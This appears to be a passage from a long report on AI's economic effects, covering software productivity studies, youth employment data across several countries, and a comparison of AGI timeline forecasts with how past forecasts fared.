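Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise on the iPhone, Android or Chrome stores.

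The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. But more apps are probably finding some users, because the number of new apps also rose. If it went from 40,000 to 100,000 a month, the number with at least ten ratings went from 8,400 to 14,000, though these apps are sharing the same total audience. Demirer and colleagues take the higher share as evidence that the extra apps aren't even giving people better choices, which is too strong a conclusion.

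People have limited time to find and try new apps, so usage might stay flat even if the apps were good. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where better code could save money.

### What slows adoption and what speeds it up

Old systems seem to have limited the gains from AI more than inexperienced staff did at the company He and colleagues studied. AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases created since 2022, but by only about 12 percent in older ones, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain. Either way, a new firm would have an advantage because it has no old code to work around. Adoption could therefore speed up even if established firms changed slowly, because firms built around AI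 could take their customers.

Some managers try to speed up adoption by requiring employees to use AI. Shopify said that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. At the company studied by He and colleagues, however, output hardly changed when management announced the target, but rose as individual developers started using AI and kept using it.

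The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling, but firms may still spend more because they use much more AI. The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856, or about $19 per pull request, in April 2026. Even the higher figure is small compared with an American engineer's salary. The company had set no limit on AI use, so the cost of the tools did not hold it back.

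Regulators can hold back a machine that could injure people, however cheap it becomes. Waymo, for example, needed permits for its driverless taxis.

AI companies have also slowed their own work, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the Hugging Face hack. How much such a pause delays automation depends partly on whether firms' gains come from practice with AI or from better models. Researchers found that developers' output kept rising over nine months of AI use, but they couldn't separate the two causes. If practice matters most, firms could keep gaining from their existing models during a pause.

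Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for the other explanation, that better models cause the gains. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain fell and then levelled off, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. If better models are the main cause, a long pause in training would soon slow the gains at firms that already use AI heavily. It would matter much less to the four-fifths of American firms that don't yet use AI.

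### Whether young workers are losing out

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for AI's effects on jobs in payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Exposure here measures how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, not how much employers use AI.

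Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others. The 19 percent gap combines both changes, so it isn't the share of jobs that disappeared. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had.

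In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers explain why they don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI use was widespread, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), another analysis of American survey data, found that the decline in exposed occupations was among young workers without a degree, although unemployment among graduates also rose slightly.

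Remote work could explain much of the decline in junior hiring. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home, and rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. New staff are harder to supervise at a distance and may learn more slowly, so employers with many remote workers have a reason to prefer experienced people.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this explanation on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They compared occupations with well above average exposure, such as financial analysts, to those with well below average exposure, such as carpenters. When they tested AI and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the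 effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

This is a serious problem for studies that rely only on AI exposure, but it doesn't settle the question. Lambert and Schindler's data run only to 2025, while the gap in the payroll data kept widening in 2026, years after the move to home working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that their gap remains when they control for remote work. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work alone doesn't obviously explain.

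The timing is also disputed. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a study of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, found that graduates' job searches in exposed fields worsened months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young workers in exposed occupations were only back to roughly their pre-pandemic position when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and have since fallen well below it. Something besides ChatGPT must have started the decline, but AI could still have made it worse later.

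Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after adding people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Nor did recent graduates do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. This suggests that AI wasn't keeping many graduates out of work altogether. It is consistent with the payroll study, because graduates who can't get office jobs may take other kinds of work, as later cohorts of young women did after AT&T mechanised its exchanges.

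Results from other countries are also mixed. In November 2026 the ifo Institute, a German research centre, reported that full-time employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since mid-2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8 percent. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports that the institute found no clear loss of youth employment across the European Union up to the end of 2024. But the institute did find weaker hiring of young people in occupations where AI can automate tasks, mainly administrative and computer support.

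Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at how much people in each occupation actually use AI and found no disproportionate effect on the young, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent for people under 30 and from 10.2 to 8.9 percent for those aged 30 to 49. The proportional fall was slightly larger for the older group.

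Canadian data suggest that AI is not the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* compares youth hiring in the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Trade disputes and rapid population growth also affected Canada's labour market over this period and could hide a small effect of AI.

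A firm that relies heavily on AI may hire very differently from the average firm. At Anthropic, the share of new technical hires who were junior fell from 27 to 9 percent after early 2025. The company acknowledges that it isn't typical. But Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, warns that if firms stop hiring young people, Europe could face unemployment and a shortage of skilled workers at the same time.

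## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasters think AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. In a large survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2098. Any comparison of these dates has to account for the difference in what machines must be able to do.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

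The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system can cost up to five times as much to run as human labour and still qualify. The median expert sees an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

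AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its latest results, released in September 2026, come from 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They gave a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance of full automation of every occupation by 2098. According to AI Impacts, respondents to the 2023 survey were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption" when answering the task question, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

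In July 2026, the combined estimate of about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, was that the first "general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation, do well on exam and programming questions, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

| Forecaster | What machines must be able to do | When forecast | Date |
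|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | All AI research | November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | Conversation, exams, programming and one assembly task | July 2026 | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Nearly all non-physical work, at a high professional standard | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
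| AI Impacts survey | Every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

### How much depends on definitions

The 56-year gap between the AI Impacts survey's forecasts for tasks and for occupations is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. It may be partly because the occupation question follows questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may remind people of duties they would overlook when thinking about "tasks". The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, at 69 years, and AI Impacts says the two questions have always had very different answers.

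The survey is weak evidence for any particular year, because changing the wording of a question can move the answer by half a century. Only 10 percent of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

Experts disagree on whether general AI already exists. An October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Twenty-two percent said it already existed, and 52 percent said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

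Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project. The experts give general AI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, which makes the overall chance by 2039 about 20 percent. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35 percent chance before 2028, and for a higher standard: AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The two groups do disagree about how quickly AI will improve, although the experts answered about six months earlier and might now expect general AI sooner.

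Neither definition matches the point at which firms would replace workers. An AI that cost five times as much as an employee could satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and still be too expensive to use. Both definitions also set a higher standard of work than many jobs require.

The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected its account of an earlier question, which described three scenarios for 2030. It had reported a 23 percent chance of the "rapid" scenario. According to the correction in *Introducing LEAP*, panel members had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone who was sure that about a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" could answer 23 percent while giving almost no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

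### Why the shortest forecasts became shorter

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The model starts with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

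uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028.

The date depends less than one might expect on how much AI speeds up coding today. If the speedup is only 4 percent, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. The larger uncertainty is whether the growth will continue at the same pace. Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

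METR then investigated the pace of research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

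They responded with several new extrapolations. Extending the trend in self-reported productivity gains puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028, while extending Anthropic's grades of how much research it has automated gives late 2027. Keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company. METR's report is also hard for outsiders to check. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

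Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that it arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and criticises people for needing METR's report to change their minds. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, nearly all the forecasters it tracks who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

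Records of real work at other companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizons would predict. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable detail, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's.

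All these forecasts also depend on companies continuing at full speed. The AI Futures Project says its dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work for safety reasons this year. A long pause would make the dates wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

### Physical work and economic growth

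Fewer forecasts deal with physical work separately. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, so its date of 2042 seems strangely early when the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give 2050 for non-physical work alone. McCluskey gives one of the earliest dates, forecasting robots that can do general physical work by around 2030. Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030.

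Forecasts of economic growth vary just as widely. Erdil's median date for American growth above 5 percent a year is more than 30 years away, while McCluskey expects at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that it would be like electricity, 24 percent that it would be like agriculture and 11 percent that it would be like the rise of humans. Electricity transformed the economy without explosive growth, so the outcome they thought most likely is compatible with fairly ordinary growth rates.

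### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 machines could not do most office work, let alone most manual work.

Carmakers also expected self-driving cars too soon. Nissan said in 2013 that it would have commercially viable self-driving cars by 2020. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public that year, but only in suburban Phoenix.

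Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is also behind schedule. In January 2025 Musk said the company planned to build about 10,000 that year and that he was confident it would build several thousand. A year later he told investors that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of such predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. His cautious dates for driverless cars have held up much better than the industry's, and in 2023 he wrote that he expected progress to be even slower than he had thought five years earlier. But he often predicted only that something wouldn't happen before a certain year, and delays can't prove such forecasts wrong.

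Progress in virtual labour has also been slower than some people predicted. In late 2024 Musk suggested that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, a period that ends in about a year.

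### Forecasts that were too slow

Most recent forecasts of AI's test results have instead been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts, including his own, with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
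|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

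On both tests, Todd was more optimistic than most of the forecasters he compares himself with, so they were usually further off. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

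Forecasters may turn out to have been most wrong about mathematical research. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the proof, and doing so could take years, but Todd says AI has since solved hundreds of other open problems.

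Forecasts of time horizons went out of date within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the best 50 percent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

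The Forecasting Research Institute's experts may be making a similar error now. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time is 2030. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. If task length doubled every seven months, the older and slower pace, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

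### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised this to about 75 percent in July. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. It calculated that at 75 percent of the predicted pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

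The group is assessing its own forecasts, but it does report its failures. In the scenario, China merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The public also showed less interest in AI than predicted, by the scenario's measure. Revenue grew faster than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion.

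In August, the AI Futures Project found that the speed-up AI gave to software research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures. By November, after METR's report, it judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up jumped within a few months or the group can't yet measure it well. Since the speed-up drives the scenario's intelligence explosion, the good overall grade is weak evidence of whether the rest of the scenario will come true.

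The dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but they were never a consensus among the group.

### Whether the errors differ between virtual and physical work

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve at computer tasks and overestimate how quickly machines would be able to work in the physical world. But the forecasts about computer tasks come mostly from surveys and tournaments about test scores, while many of those about physical work were promises by companies with something to sell. Forecasts about physical work can also underestimate progress, as Holson's first list of robot tasks did.

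The accuracy of past forecasts also depends on whether they predicted AI's abilities or its economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but correctly expected it to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

A fairer comparison uses company leaders' forecasts for both kinds of work. Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI, and that advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road in about a year and a half, and more than seven years later it is still far short of that number.
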